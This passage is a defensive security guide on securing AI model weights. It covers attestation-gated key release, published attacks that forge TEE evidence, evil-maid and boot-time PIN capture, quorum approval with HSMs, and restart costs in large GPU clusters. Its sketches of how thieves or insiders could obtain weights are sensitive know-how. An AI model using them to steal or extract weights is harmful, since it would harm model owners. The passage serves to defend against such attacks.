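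Old images left on the approved list are easy to overlook. Suppose version 3 of the loading program has a bug that lets an attacker run code inside it. The owner installs version 4 on every server but leaves version 3's hash on the list. An attacker who controls a host can then start version 3 on an approved machine, receive the data key and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another name for a TEE).

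To prevent this, the owner removes the old hash as soon as the last server has been upgraded. Any server that still has version 3 will then fail its next restart, which is inconvenient but correct. If the policy accepts every image with the owner's signature instead of listing hashes, it also needs a minimum version number, because the signature on version 3 remains valid. If someone may already have exploited the bug, the owner should also replace the data key.

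### Attacks that forge the evidence

Attestation also depends on signing keys inside the chips. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published at least six attacks that can expose those keys or otherwise forge the evidence.

| Attack | Published | Systems | What the attacker needs | Result for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment | Forged SGX evidence |
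| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access, a device under €50 | Can expose SGX signing keys |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host, under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX evidence, and misuse of NVIDIA GPU evidence |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's firmware | Forged SEV-SNP evidence |
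| BadFuse | May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan processors | Control of the host's software and firmware | Forged evidence for any firmware version |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the host, under $200 | Forged TDX evidence |

The physical attacks all use an interposer, a device placed between the CPU and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap's researchers could build theirs from second-hand electronics. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, says data-centre maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

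For AI companies, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most worrying of the 2025 attacks. The researchers extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so attestations forged with that key would have passed a policy that required the latest firmware. They also presented NVIDIA attestation evidence from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU programs without any TEE protection.

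DDRop makes this kind of attack more practical. It makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the CPU keeps using old data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. The new device runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes. On Intel TDX, the attack could also switch a confidential VM into debug mode. The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

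In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind and that it would not issue a vulnerability number. It recommended an integrity-checking mode, available on recent Xeon processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change Intel's position. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix for TEE.fail, and both companies say DDRop is also outside their threat models.

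The problem would be hard to fix anyway. Intel's older PC processors encrypted memory in a way that changed with every write, which prevented this type of attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave that up on servers to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, and has said that an update can't change the encryption circuits in existing chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

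The two software attacks are worse in that a hostile host administrator can carry them out remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD has released firmware updates against Fabricked. A key-release policy that requires the updated firmware should withhold keys from machines that are still vulnerable.

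BadFuse is harder to exclude. AMD designed its signing keys so that old firmware cannot pose as new firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and the secret for firmware version v comes from hashing that seed repeatedly:

secret for version v = hash applied 255 − v times to the seed

Firmware with the secret for version 9 can hash it once more to get the secret for version 8, but can't reverse the hash to get the secret for version 10. This all relies on the seed staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. They first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited missing write protection in the circuits that store the seed. Anyone with the seed can sign as any firmware version, so requiring a minimum version in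 the policy doesn't stop them. An owner should exclude Milan processors from the list of approved machines.

Outsiders also have to trust the chip makers. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify signing keys on behalf of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could produce valid evidence without having a chip. This is mainly a concern at SL5, where the attacker may be a state with influence over a manufacturer.

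### Machines the attacker owns

A release policy that accepts any genuine processor is vulnerable to an attacker who owns a server. Suppose a thief has copied the encrypted weights and buys a second-hand server with a suitable Intel processor. The thief can take as long as necessary to extract the processor's signing key, with no guards or cameras nearby. They then request the data key and sign evidence that contains the approved image hash, the correct nonce and their own public key. The key service receives only these messages and cannot distinguish them from an approved machine's, so it encrypts the data key with the thief's public key. The thief can then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

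WireTap's researchers similarly used forged evidence to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain system whose machines share a secret, and obtained that secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they later recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary machines.

The remedy is to accept only particular machines. Each processor has its own identity, which the owner can record when the server arrives. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of processors in physically secure locations, and Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates. Someone who rents servers may not know which machine will run the VM after a restart, so the cloud provider has to vouch for its machines. *TEE Anchor* proposes a system that lets organisations do this.

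If the owner accepts attestations only from listed machines, a thief has to steal a signing key from one of them. The locks and guards that protect those machines then also protect the attestation. But a technician who gets a few minutes alone with a listed server might take its signing key and use it later from home. The owner should remove a server from the list after any unexplained access and inspect it before adding it again.

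### Results in the eight attack situations

The table assumes that the policy accepts only listed machines and meets the other conditions above. Without the list, anyone who can copy the encrypted weights, reach the key service and forge evidence can bypass the check.

| Attack situation | Result | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied or stolen storage | Protects | The thief has no listed machine |
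| 2. Theft of the whole machine while off | Protects once the owner removes the machine from the list | Until then, the machine can get the key if it can reach the key service |
| 3. Altered boot software | Protects if the measurements cover the altered part | The new hash matches no approved image |
| 4. Hostile host administrator | Protects on sound hardware | Flaws such as those in EPYC Milan let the administrator forge evidence |
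| 5. Physical attack on a running machine | No protection | The key is already in memory, and the attacker may also steal the signing key |
| 6. Compromised key-service administrator | No protection | One policy edit is enough |
| 7. Compromise of the approved program while it runs | No protection | The program already has the weights, although the owner can refuse its next request |
| 8. Approved machine started for an unapproved purpose | No protection, though logs may reveal it | The hardware and software are all approved |

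Remote attestation's main advantage over a TPM and Tang is in the fourth situation, where neither gives any protection. It also makes a stolen server easier to deal with, because the owner can delete one entry from a list instead of replacing a Tang key and rebinding every other machine.

The employee who starts a spare server at night still succeeds. The key service's log is more useful than Tang's, however, because it records which model the server requested. The owner could set a policy of refusing all requests outside planned maintenance hours. That would stop the employee on most nights, but it would also keep every server down after an unplanned power cut until someone changed the policy.

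## Release approved by people

If an employee starts a spare server at night, the server passes every hardware and software check, but a colleague might notice that nobody had planned a restart. If the key service needs that colleague's approval to release the key, the colleague can refuse. However, every restart then has to wait until somebody answers, including a legitimate one after a power cut.

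The table lists five forms of approval, roughly from weakest to strongest. "The key" here means whichever key decrypts the weights or the disk that holds them.

| Form | What an attacker needs for approval | Where the key becomes readable | What altered boot software could capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passphrase at the console or over a remote session | The passphrase | The server's memory | The passphrase and the key |
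| TPM with PIN | The PIN and the machine | The server's memory, and the bus if the TPM is a separate chip | The PIN, but not the key if the TPM's policy covers the altered software |
| One approver at a key service | One person's consent or login | The server's memory | Nothing the approver enters, but the key when it arrives |
| Quorum at an HSM | Several people's consent or signing keys | The server's memory, though the wrapping key stays in the HSM | Nothing the approvers enter, but the data key when it arrives |
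| Key service kept offline until needed | The same as above, while the service is connected | The server's memory | Nothing the approvers enter, but the data key when it arrives |

### A passphrase at the console or over the network

The simplest form of human approval is the start-up passphrase that Red Hat ruled out for data centres. An operator types it at the server's keyboard, and an early-boot program uses it to decrypt the disk's volume key. An administrator can also add a small SSH server to the early-boot software so that the operator can enter the passphrase remotely (SSH is a standard protocol for encrypted remote sessions).

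In both cases, software loaded from the unencrypted part of the disk handles the passphrase. Someone with brief access to the machine can replace that software with a version that records the passphrase, and come back later for the disk. Security researchers call this an *evil maid* attack, after a hotel maid who tampers with a guest's laptop. mjg59 (2015) writes in *Anti Evil Maid 2 Turbo Edition* that most disk encryption systems are vulnerable to it.

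The attacker may not have to open the case. Insinuator's *Insecure Boot* describes a test on Ubuntu 25.04 in which cancelling the password prompt nine times opened an administrator's command line. The tester then used a prepared USB drive to add a script to the early-boot files, and the script ran with full privileges the next time the owner unlocked the disk. Secure Boot did not prevent this, because Linux distributions generally sign the kernel but not the early-boot files, which are built on each machine. Fedora 42 was also vulnerable, but openSUSE Tumbleweed's default installation was not, because it encrypts the boot partition. Owners can set a kernel option that stops the machine instead of opening the command line, but an attacker who removes the disk can still edit the files on another computer.

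Remote entry adds the risk of connecting to the wrong machine. Silvenga points out that the early-boot SSH server's identity key is unprotected. The server has to read this key before anyone unlocks the disk, so an intruder can copy it and set up an imitation server. The operator's SSH program would accept the imitation without a warning.

Before sending the passphrase, a tool called FDEunlock compares the server's early-boot files with trusted checksums and measures how long the server takes to reply, since a machine in another place may reply more slowly, according to FDEunlock's *Host checkers*. Neither check is reliable against a capable attacker. Altered software can report the old checksums. The default tolerance for the reply time is 10 milliseconds, and light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so an imitation server 1,000 km away could still pass.

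### A TPM that also requires a PIN

A TPM can require a PIN as well as the correct register values before it returns the secret. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures*, the encryption keys stay out of the computer's memory until someone enters the PIN. An attacker who steals the server therefore can't get the keys just by switching it on.

Requiring a person to approve key release defeats many of the attacks on automatic unlocking described earlier. Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) demonstrates bus sniffing with €140 of equipment, a malicious device that reads memory directly, and a software attack called BitPixie. All three work only if BitLocker has no PIN. According to heise online's *Attack bypasses BitLocker using Windows Recovery Environment*, the researchers behind a more recent attack on the Windows recovery system call a PIN the only reliable protection.

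The TPM itself should check the PIN. If the disk software checks it instead, an attacker who has sniffed the TPM's secret can copy the disk and try PINs on a faster computer. A TPM can limit the number of guesses, and *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* notes that some TPMs also count a sudden loss of power after a guess as a failure. If a TPM allowed one guess every ten minutes, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take 19 years.

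An attacker can also use the limit to keep a server down by entering wrong PINs. systemd's manual warns that this can lock users out for a long time, and that the lockout applies to the whole TPM. The owner therefore needs a separate recovery key, which unlocks the disk without the PIN. Microsoft says users who forget their PIN get this key from their organisation's support team. Anyone who can persuade the team to read out the key doesn't need the PIN, so the team should verify callers as carefully as it would verify someone asking for the weights.

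A fake prompt can still capture the PIN. mjg59 describes altered boot software that asks for the PIN, sends it to the attacker, displays a message that the computer must restart to finish installing updates, and then deletes itself. The TPM has not released anything, because the altered software changed the registers, but the attacker now knows the PIN. If they later steal the machine with its original software in place, they can enter the PIN and capture the key on its way from the TPM. *Attacking the BitLocker boot process* (2009) had already presented five attacks of this kind, which rely on sequences of actions and break neither the TPM nor the encryption.

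Replacing the PIN with a hardware token does not solve this problem. systemd supports USB tokens that the operator has to touch and unlock with the token's own PIN, but the token then sends its secret to the server, where altered boot software could copy it.

### Checking the machine before entering the PIN

The machine can instead prove itself to the person first. In security researcher Joanna Rutkowska's Anti Evil Maid scheme, the TPM seals a secret phrase to the approved boot software, so seeing the phrase on the screen is meant to show that the software is unaltered. However, the phrase never changes, so an attacker who learns it can build it into a fake start-up screen. The Invisible Things (2011), the blog that introduced the scheme, describes an attacker who learns the phrase by copying the USB stick that contains it in sealed form and starting the computer with the copy. An extra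 TPM password makes this harder.

mjg59's version displays a six-digit code that changes with the time, like the codes many people use to log in to websites. The TPM seals the seed for the codes, and the person's phone has the same seed. If the two codes match, the person enters the PIN. An old code is useless to an attacker. Heads, an open-source firmware, uses such a code, and its TPM also checks the disk's encryption header before returning the key, which should block the disk substitution described earlier.

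Codes work well for someone sitting in front of the machine. An operator who connects remotely can't be sure which machine produced the code, since an attacker could start the genuine server, read its current code and display it on an imitation. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* recommends remote attestation for servers.

A PIN also prevents unattended restarts, and Microsoft concedes that this makes remotely managed machines harder to update. Its solution, Network Unlock, lets a machine with a PIN start unattended if it has a wired connection to a particular server, which brings back automatic key release. The PIN still protects a machine that burglars take away, but an employee can start a spare server inside the building without entering it.

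### One approver at a key service

With a key service, the approver uses a separate computer and types nothing into the restarting server. Vault, HashiCorp's store for keys and passwords, can do this through a feature called *control groups*. According to HashiCorp's *Manage access to Vault with joint controller authorization*, the requesting program first receives a temporary token, which it exchanges for the secret once the approver has agreed. The owner can set different requirements for different operations. In HashiCorp's example, reading a secret takes one administrator's approval, while creating one takes approval from an administrator and a "superuser".

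Approvers need to know when a request is waiting. According to the OpenBao project, its open-source offshoot of Vault does not notify them, so the requester has to send them a reference to the request. If a server restarts at 3 a.m., a program therefore has to send the reference to whoever is on duty, and that person has to be able to tell the program's messages from fake ones.

OpenBao's design for this feature forbids requesters from approving their own requests by default, which is essential for stopping an employee who requests the key at night. But its example policy lets an approval stay valid for five days. Half an hour would be more sensible for a restart, because anyone who controls the requesting program can use a leftover approval to collect the key later.

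Altered boot software on the server cannot compromise the approver's login, but it can read the data key from memory after release. Without attestation, the approver has no evidence of what software the server is running. The approver's laptop also becomes a target, since an attacker who controls it can approve a release without the approver's knowledge.

### Splitting a key among several people

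One way to build a quorum is to give people shares using Shamir's secret sharing, the same method Clevis uses to combine a TPM with Tang.

Suppose three people each get a share of a secret number, and any two of them should be able to recover it. The secret is 13. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The program picks a random number, here 10, and uses it as the slope of a line:

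f(x) = 13 + 10x

The shares are the values of the line at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 23, which leaves 6
- f(2) = 33, which leaves 16
- f(3) = 43, which leaves 9

The program gives one share to each person and erases the secret and the slope. Later, the people with the shares 6 and 9 meet. Their points on the line are (1, 6) and (3, 9), so the slope is:

(9 − 6) / (3 − 1) = 3/2

Modulo 17, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which reduces to 1. The slope is therefore 3 × 9 = 27, which reduces to 10. Going back one step from the first point gives f(0) = 6 − 10 = −4, and adding 17 gives the secret, 13.

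One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The person with the share 6 knows that the line passes through (1, 6), but for every possible secret s, a line with slope 6 − s passes through that point, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely.

For a real 256-bit key, the program uses a prime number larger than 2²⁵⁶ instead of 17. A quorum of three needs a curve with two random coefficients, because two points don't determine a parabola, and larger quorums need more coefficients.

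The basic scheme doesn't detect wrong shares. If the first person entered 7 instead of 6, the calculation would give 6 instead of 13. The program would then fail to decrypt the weights, but the failure wouldn't show which person had entered the wrong share. An insider could delay a restart this way without being identified.

### Rebuilding a key or approving its use

Secret sharing protects the key only until a computer collects enough shares and rebuilds the key in its memory, which it has to do to decrypt anything. If that computer is the restarting server and an attacker has altered its boot software, the attacker gets the key and no longer needs the quorum. Replacing an approver who leaves is also awkward. The owner has to issue new shares and make sure people destroy the old ones, since enough old shares can still rebuild the key.

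With an HSM, the approvers can instead authorise the *use* of a key that remains inside the device. In CloudHSM, an HSM service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the HSM issues a token for the operation. Each approver signs the token with their own private key, and one of them submits it once it has enough signatures. AWS says a quorum can be required for using keys as well as for managing them. To replace an approver, the owner changes the list of accepted public keys.

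Securosys, a maker of HSMs, lets an owner combine several groups of approvers, each with its own quorum. For example, an owner could require approval from two of four security staff and one of three data-centre managers. The policy can also have a time lock, which delays use of the approval, and a timeout, after which the approval expires. If the owner sets the timeout to zero, the approval never expires, which would be a serious mistake for restarts.

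Some HSMs combine both methods. With Thales' Luna HSMs, approvers have physical keys, which they connect through a separate PIN entry device. Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* describes an option to split a role's secret among several of these keys and add a PIN to each. The secret that the approvers recombine gives access to the HSM, but it is not the wrapping key itself. According to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, an owner can also use an existing physical key for another HSM. This saves work, but a thief who steals enough keys can then open more than one device.

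The hardware security module (HSM) keeps only the wrapping key secret. After the quorum approves a release, the HSM unwraps the data key and the key service sends it to the server, which holds it in memory in readable form. An attacker who captures the data key can decrypt the version of the weights it encrypts without another approval, but can't unwrap the keys of other models.

The quorum also has to approve changes to its own rules. Otherwise, an administrator could lower the quorum from three people to one before making a request. CloudHSM prevents this by requiring the current quorum to approve any change in its size, according to AWS. Backups need protection too, because if the owner keeps an ordinary backup of the wrapping key in a safe, anyone who can open the safe can get the key without the quorum's approval. Thales requires two kinds of physical key to back up or restore a device's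 contents.

### Keeping the key service offline

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose an offline key service, an approach they call "controlled availability", to reduce unexpected attempts to use the key. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can't edit the service's policy unless someone has connected the service.

For example, if staff connect the service for ten minutes once a month, it is reachable about 0.02% of the time. However, an attacker who can cause a power cut can choose when staff connect it. During those ten minutes, the service should accept only the request the approvers expect and refuse all policy changes. Staff can compare its log with the list of servers that restarted, since an extra decryption in the log would suggest theft.

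The key service could also stay off the network permanently. An operator would carry the server's request to it on a USB drive and carry the encrypted data key back. Both files are tiny, even for a 2 TB model, because the weights never go through the service. The USB drive could carry malware to the service, so the service should accept only a short message in a fixed format.

An offline service reduces the time available for an attack but doesn't make the approved server any safer, because the data key still ends up in that server's memory.

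### Choosing the size of the quorum

A larger quorum is harder to subvert but also harder to assemble. Suppose there are five approvers, each with an 80% chance of being reachable when a server restarts and a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control. If all these chances are independent, the probability that at least k of the five are reachable is:

P(at least k) = sum over j from k to 5 of C(5, j) × 0.8ʲ × 0.2⁵⁻ʲ

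C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from five. Replacing 0.8 with 0.05 and 0.2 with 0.95 gives the probability that an attacker controls a quorum.

| Quorum | Enough approvers are reachable | An attacker controls enough approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

With one restart a month, a quorum of three would be short of people about once every 17 months, and a quorum of two about once every 12 years. For valuable weights, three is still the better choice because it is about 20 times less likely to be subverted. It also follows AWS's advice to have at least two more officers than the quorum requires. Adding two approvers, so that three of seven are needed, would raise availability to 99.5% but triple the chance of subversion to about 0.38%, because an attacker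 would have more people to choose from.

The chances of each approver being unreachable or compromised are correlated. The power cut that stops the servers may also stop the company's messaging system, and all five approvers may be asleep or at the same conference. They probably also use the same approval app and the same kind of laptop, so an attacker could compromise all of them through one software flaw.

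Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a shared flaw, in addition to the separate risks. The chance that a quorum of three is subverted then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring a fourth approver would reduce it only to about 1.0%. The owner would then gain more from having approvers use different devices and work in different departments than from adding another signature.

### What the approver sees and signs

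An approver who gets the message "Server restart: approve?" can't make a useful decision. The message should describe one specific release:

```
Release the data key for:   model M, version 4
Machine:                    processor 7F21, rack 12
Software measurement:       a41f...9c02 (loading program 4.1)
Attestation:                passed
Recipient's public key:     63be...1d70
Purpose:                    restart after power cut, ticket 8817
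Requested by:               night operator, Hall B
Nonce:                      c09e...42aa
Expires:                    03:25 UTC, 30 minutes after request
```

Each approver's device signs the whole message, so changing any field invalidates the signature. The following table explains the most important fields.

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | An approval for a harmless model could release the key to a dangerous one |
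| Machine | An attacker could use the approval for another server |
| Software measurement | The right machine could be running altered software |
| Recipient's public key | A hostile administrator could substitute their own key |
| Purpose | Approvers couldn't distinguish a planned restart from a private job |
| Nonce | An attacker could reuse the approval at the next restart |
| Expiry | Somebody could collect approvals now and use them next month |

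The key service or HSM must compare the signed fields with the actual request before it unwraps anything. It can do this for every field except the purpose, so checking the purpose is the approver's main job. The approver should look for the ticket in the maintenance system instead of trusting the link in the message.

People are bad at comparing long strings of letters and numbers, so the approver's device should match the measurement against a signed list and display the program's name and version. The device should also verify the attestation on its own. If it only displays a "passed" result sent by the key service, whoever controls that service can fake the result.

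CloudHSM's older signing procedure falls short of this. In AWS's example, an officer signs the token file with a general-purpose encryption program, which prompts for a passphrase but shows nothing about what the officer is approving. An owner who uses such a procedure for restarts should add a program that shows the request and checks that the token belongs to it.

### Deception, habit, coercion and absence

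A quorum doesn't help if every approver sees the same false information. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign each large transfer. The hackers had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transfers, so that it showed a routine transfer when the signatures actually gave the hackers control of the wallet. An approver should therefore read the release message on a separate device, with software that did not come from the key service.

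Approving requests out of habit is probably a more common problem. In September 2022, an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems repeatedly sent login requests to the contractor's phone. According to Uber, the contractor rejected them at first but eventually accepted one. Alex Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft, wrote that year that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try.

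Both examples are about logins, and people who approve the release of valuable weights are likely to be more careful. But they will expect requests after a power cut, which makes a false one easier to hide. If 500 servers restart and each needs three approvals, staff must give 1,500 approvals in a few minutes, and nobody will read every request. Approving a whole cluster at once reduces the number of decisions, but each approval then releases keys to more servers. Typing part of the ticket number to approve a request takes more attention than pressing a button. An owner can also send an occasional false request as a drill and measure how many people approve it.

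Criminals can also threaten approvers. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. With a quorum, criminals have to threaten several people, who should preferably be in different cities. The owner should keep the approvers' names private and give them a duress code, which looks like a normal approval but raises an alarm and blocks the release. A time lock delays the release so that colleagues have a chance to notice the threat, but it delays every legitimate restart by the same amount.

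Pressure can also come from inside the company. If three approvers report to the same manager and the manager orders them to approve, the quorum is in effect one person. Choosing approvers from departments with different managers is an easy remedy.

When a service is down and only two of the three required approvers answer, one of them may be tempted to use the absent colleague's PIN or physical key. An on-duty rota and trained substitutes make this less likely. The owner should also decide in advance how long a model can stay offline. If the limit is only five minutes, requiring a quorum at every restart is the wrong method, because staff will soon find a way around it.

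### Results in the eight attack situations

Approval and attestation check different things, and a key service can require both. *Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release* (Gururaj, 2025) describes a system sold by Fortanix that releases a key only when the attestation, policy and quorum conditions are all met. The paper is a vendor's account and includes no test results.

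The table is for a system in which a quorum approves requests on separate devices and an HSM enforces the decision. In the right-hand column, the system also has an attestation policy with a list of approved machines.

| Attack situation | Quorum without attestation | Quorum with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied or stolen storage | Protects unless the thief deceives the approvers | Protects, because the thief also needs a listed machine |
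| 2. Theft of the whole machine while off | Protects unless the burglars deceive the approvers | Protects on the same condition until the owner removes the machine from the list, and fully afterwards |
| 3. Altered boot software | No protection, because the restart looks normal | Protects if the measurements cover the altered part |
| 4. Hostile host administrator | No protection | Protects on sound hardware |
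| 5. Physical attack on a running machine | No protection for weights in memory, but a forced restart does not release the key by itself | The same |
| 6. Compromised key-service administrator | Protects if the quorum also controls policy changes and backups | The same |
| 7. Compromise of the approved program while it runs | No protection, though approvers can refuse the next restart | The same |
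| 8. Approved machine started for an unapproved purpose | Protects if the approvers check the purpose | The same |

Passphrases and TPMs with PINs are weaker forms of approval. A passphrase protects the weights on a stolen disk or server as long as the thief doesn't know it, but altered boot software can capture the passphrase, and an employee who knows it can start the model alone. With a TPM and a PIN, an employee who knows the PIN can also start the model alone.

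In the fifth situation, approval is most useful against an attacker who cuts the power so that the weights pass through a newly fitted probe when the server restarts. Before approving the release, an approver can ask why the server stopped and have somebody inspect it. This works only if approvers treat an unexplained restart as a possible attack. If they approve the release quickly to restore service, the weights pass through the probe just as they would after an automatic release.

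The employee in the eighth situation can falsely give "routine maintenance" as the purpose in the request. The approvers can check this against the maintenance calendar, but they have no reason to refuse if the employee schedules a real restart and runs the outside client's work afterwards.

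## Restarting a cluster and its key service

Restarts in a large cluster are too frequent for approvers to question each one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades and similar work, but the other 419 were unexpected, nearly 8 a day. One failed GPU could force the whole job to restart, but software handled almost all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. A quorum of three would have had to give 1,257 approvals for the unexpected interruptions alone.

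Servers now fail less often, but clusters have grown. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the rate per server is about 40% lower than for Llama 3, but the job stopped about 9 times a day. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. This figure is less certain because it is nearly three times the number expected from the lower rate, and the paper describes it as an estimate in one place and as production data in another.

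Clusters that serve finished models can have even more restarts for their size. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, counted 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on an NVIDIA cluster with 918 GPUs, or about 46 a day. Each restart affected a single *replica*, a copy of a model that typically runs on eight GPUs or fewer.

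### What a 15-minute wait costs

The idle time is the number of restarts, times the number of GPUs that have to wait, times the delay per restart. The table assumes approval takes 15 minutes.

| System | Restarts a day | GPUs waiting each time | Idle GPU-hours a day | Share of the cluster's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | 7.8 | 16,000 | 31,000 | 8.1% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 9.2 | 32,000 | 74,000 | 9.6% |
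| NVIDIA's serving cluster | 46 | About 6 | 70 | 0.3% |

The 15-minute approval delays would have added up to 1.7 million GPU-hours over the 54 days of Llama 3 training, or about $3.4 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The loss is large because the GPUs train in step, so they all wait when one server is delayed. Salpekar and colleagues found that at 100,000 GPUs, recovery alone took up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, so adding 15 minutes for approval would leave no time for training.

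In the serving cluster, the idle GPUs hardly matter because the other replicas keep answering users. The problem is the approvers' time, since a quorum of three would have to give 138 approvals a day.

### Restarts that don't need a new key

If only the serving program crashes, the confidential VM around it keeps running and can hold the data key in its encrypted memory. The replacement program then needs nothing from the key service. If the operator gives every program its own VM, the VM stops with the program, and the replacement has to get the key from the key service again.

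Estimates of how many failures are this mild vary widely. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues judged that at least 77% of the restarts left the GPUs and their memory usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovery during training, cites evidence that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a 256-GPU study. An owner should measure the share on their own cluster.

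NVIDIA's new recovery system leaves the weights in GPU memory. A separate process owns that memory, so a replacement program can attach to the weights without loading them again. In tests, replicas recovered in under 7 seconds. With encrypted weights, this would avoid another key release and another transfer of the weights from CPU to GPU. The process that owns the memory would have to be part of the measured image.

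A failure of the whole server does require a new key. *LUMEN* (2026), another paper on recovery, lists host crashes, kernel panics, power events and planned reboots as causes. Each of these stops every program on the server.

### Approving a cold start and an allowance

People can approve rare decisions and leave frequent ones to machines. A quorum approves each new software image, each change to the release policy, and each *cold start* (a start after the whole cluster has stopped). Attested machines then receive keys automatically, up to an *allowance*, a maximum number of releases in a set period.

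In a cluster of 500 servers with eight GPUs each, the quorum's approval of a cold start might let every listed server collect the data key once within two hours. For the next 30 days, the key service could release up to five more keys a day without further approval, and a sixth request in a day would go to the quorum.

At Meta's recent rate, 500 servers would have 1.15 interruptions a day. If these were independent, more than five would occur in one day only about once every two years. But servers often fail together, for instance when a rack loses power and eight servers stop. The quorum would then have to approve some of the restarts, which is reasonable after an unusual event.

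A faulty program can also use up the allowance. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), staff sometimes had to stop a serving program that kept crashing. If each crash led to a new key request, one server could use all five of the day's releases in minutes, so the key service should also limit requests per server. The key service needs to keep its counts in storage that an intruder can't reset or roll back. Otherwise, restarting it would restore the full allowance.

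The allowance limits unauthorised use, so an employee could start five spare servers at night but not fifty. A stricter rule would release a key to a spare only when another server has stopped. The employee would then have to take a working server out of service first, and colleagues might notice. The allowance does not protect against theft, because a thief needs only one data key to decrypt the whole model. Attestation and the list of approved machines have to prevent theft.

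Attestation results should also expire. In the Fortanix system that Gururaj describes, a machine that passes attestation gets a short-lived certificate to present to the key service, and it has to pass again once the certificate expires.

### When one server fails

If a power supply fails at 3 a.m. and stops one server, the cluster's software starts a spare. The spare receives the data key without anyone having to wake up, because it passes attestation and is on the list of approved machines. The key service records the release and reduces the number of releases still allowed that day from five to four.

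The owner needs several spares on the list because broken servers can be out for repair for a long time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many repairs require the vendor. At that rate, 500 servers would have 10 to 25 failures a month. The owner should inspect a repaired server before putting it back on the list, as after any unexplained access.

An attacker can still cut the power to capture the weights through a newly fitted probe. To prevent this, the key service can refuse to release the key automatically to any server that restarts outside planned maintenance, and give it to a spare instead. Someone then inspects the original server during the day. This requires more spares, because even a harmless kernel crash will take a server out of use until it is inspected.

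### When an update changes every measurement

A security update to the kernel gives every server a new measurement, which the key service will reject until the owner approves it. Meta's kernel and firmware upgrades interrupted Llama 3 training at least once a day. Asking a quorum to approve a new image every day would encourage careless approvals, so the owner should combine routine updates into one weekly image and seek separate approval only for urgent fixes.

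The order of the steps matters:

1. Two people build the image separately and compare the hashes.
2. The quorum adds the new hash to the approved list, with one extra key release for each server over the next two days.
3. One server installs the update and restarts. If it gets its key and runs the model correctly, the others follow in groups of 25.
4. When the last server has restarted, the key service removes the old hash.

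The extra releases in step 2 are necessary because 500 planned restarts would exceed the daily allowance of five. If someone skips that step, the first server fails to get its key and the rollout stops with 499 servers still running. Skipping it is much worse if all 500 servers have already installed the update and are waiting to restart, because a power cut would bring them all back with an unapproved image. Servers should therefore not install an image until the quorum has approved it.

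### When the whole site loses power

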